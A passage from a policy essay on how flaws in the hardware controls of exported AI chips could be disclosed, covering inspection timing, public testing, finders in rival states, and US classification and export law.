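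However, one of the parties receiving the notice may want to cheat. If the notice included the method, that party could begin moving chips on day 30, with 57 of the 100 data centers still unchecked. It would be safer to tell all parties immediately that the control on this model has failed, and to withhold the method until inspectors finish on day 70. The announcement would still help an attacker, since Ledger's engineers resumed their attack on TROPIC01 after learning only that an attack was possible. But the university took a year to find this flaw, and even a good hint probably wouldn't reduce that to ten weeks.

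The parties would also need evidence that the flaw was real, since a state could otherwise invent one to get inspectors into a rival's data centers. They could choose a chip at random and have the university defeat its control in front of observers, without revealing the method. The university could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its paper on the first day, as the Megamos researchers did.

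**Public testing.** If testers find the flaw before export, no inspections are necessary. Suppose ten outside teams each find flaws like this at a rate of 0.2 a year. The chance that at least one team finds it in a six-month test is then 63%. The 37% chance that every team misses it is a large risk for 100,000 chips, so a rule about flaws found later is still necessary.

A hostile team could join the test and keep its findings secret. If it were as skilled as each of the ten honest teams, it would have about a 10% chance of finding the flaw in six months. That is much lower than the honest teams' combined chance, but a state could fund ten teams of its own.

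A small separate processor, as in the FlexHEG proposal, would be easier to open to testers than a whole AI chip, and closer in complexity to Raspberry Pi's microcontroller. The vendor or a government would have to lend out hardware, because few universities can afford to damage AI servers. Vendors introduce a new generation of AI chips about every year or two, so a six-month delay would take up a quarter to a half of the time between generations.

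It would be best to combine the rules. Vendors would open the control to public testing before export. For a flaw found later, the university would notify the vendor and the relying governments on the same day. It would tell both that the control had failed and give the vendor the attack method. Inspectors would start immediately, and the university would publish in full on day 90 whether or not the vendor had a corrected chip. The main change from ordinary CVD is that the relying governments learn of the failure on the first day. In the example, this has very little downside and gives inspectors time to visit every data center before owners can read the paper.

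This arrangement depends on having enough inspectors. If they could visit only three data centers a week, they would need about 33 weeks, and the university would have to choose between publishing early and waiting more than twice as long. A government that plans to rely on chips should therefore keep the ability to check them in person.

### Finders in rival states

China's 2021 rules allow a researcher in China to tell the American vendor and the Chinese authorities about a flaw before publishing it, but not the US government. The Chinese government could then know about the flaw while the US government waited for the vendor to report it. A law requiring vendors to tell the enforcing government within a day or two would shorten this delay, even though it couldn't bind the researcher.

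A Chinese researcher might also decide not to warn the vendor. If the Chinese government wants its companies to have more AI chips, it may reward researchers who find a way around the controls and keep it secret. Researchers in the US or Europe may disagree with export controls too, and some might publish a flaw without first warning the vendor because they think owners should control their own hardware.

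Access to AI tools may help American vendors find flaws first. Anthropic's terms excluded Chinese and Russian companies from the bug-finding model that Nvidia and other US firms received early. Mosk found that, as a side effect, independent researchers who had worked only on the favored firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and shifted their efforts to other vendors. If the same happens with the control software on AI chips, vendors may fix more flaws, but outsiders will have less independent evidence of how secure the controls are. Mosk studied software, so the finding may not apply to flaws in silicon.

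### Classification and export controls

The US government generally can't classify research that it doesn't own, control or pay for. A university that finds a flaw through research it funded itself can therefore usually refuse a request to keep the flaw secret. The university has less freedom if it works under a government contract that restricts publication, or if officials gave it classified information about the chip. Before accepting confidential design files or research funding, a research group should find out who can stop it from publishing.

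Classification would also make a flaw harder to manage. The government couldn't freely share details with vendor engineers without security clearances, foreign data centers or a treaty partner. Huizenga's text requires Commerce to report to Congress in unclassified form but allows a classified annex. Commerce would have good reasons to put attack methods in the annex. But if it also put its estimates of the attacks' costs in the annex, allies and the public would have no official figure to help them judge how far to trust the controls.

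US export controls on technical information could perversely require a license to send a foreign treaty partner a confidential warning, but not to post the whole attack online. The rules generally exempt published information and university research that the researchers are free to publish. But they restrict the transfer of unpublished technology for advanced chips to people in certain countries, and sometimes to foreigners in the US. A researcher who agrees to keep part of a finding secret indefinitely may lose the exemption for publishable research.

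US export rules have an exception for vulnerability disclosure, but it is part of the controls on hacking software and doesn't clearly cover AI chip technology. The Commerce Department could settle this when it writes regulations under the Chip Security Act. It could exempt good-faith research from the requirement to report tampering, allow confidential warnings without a license, and require vendors to tell it promptly when they learn that a control has failed.
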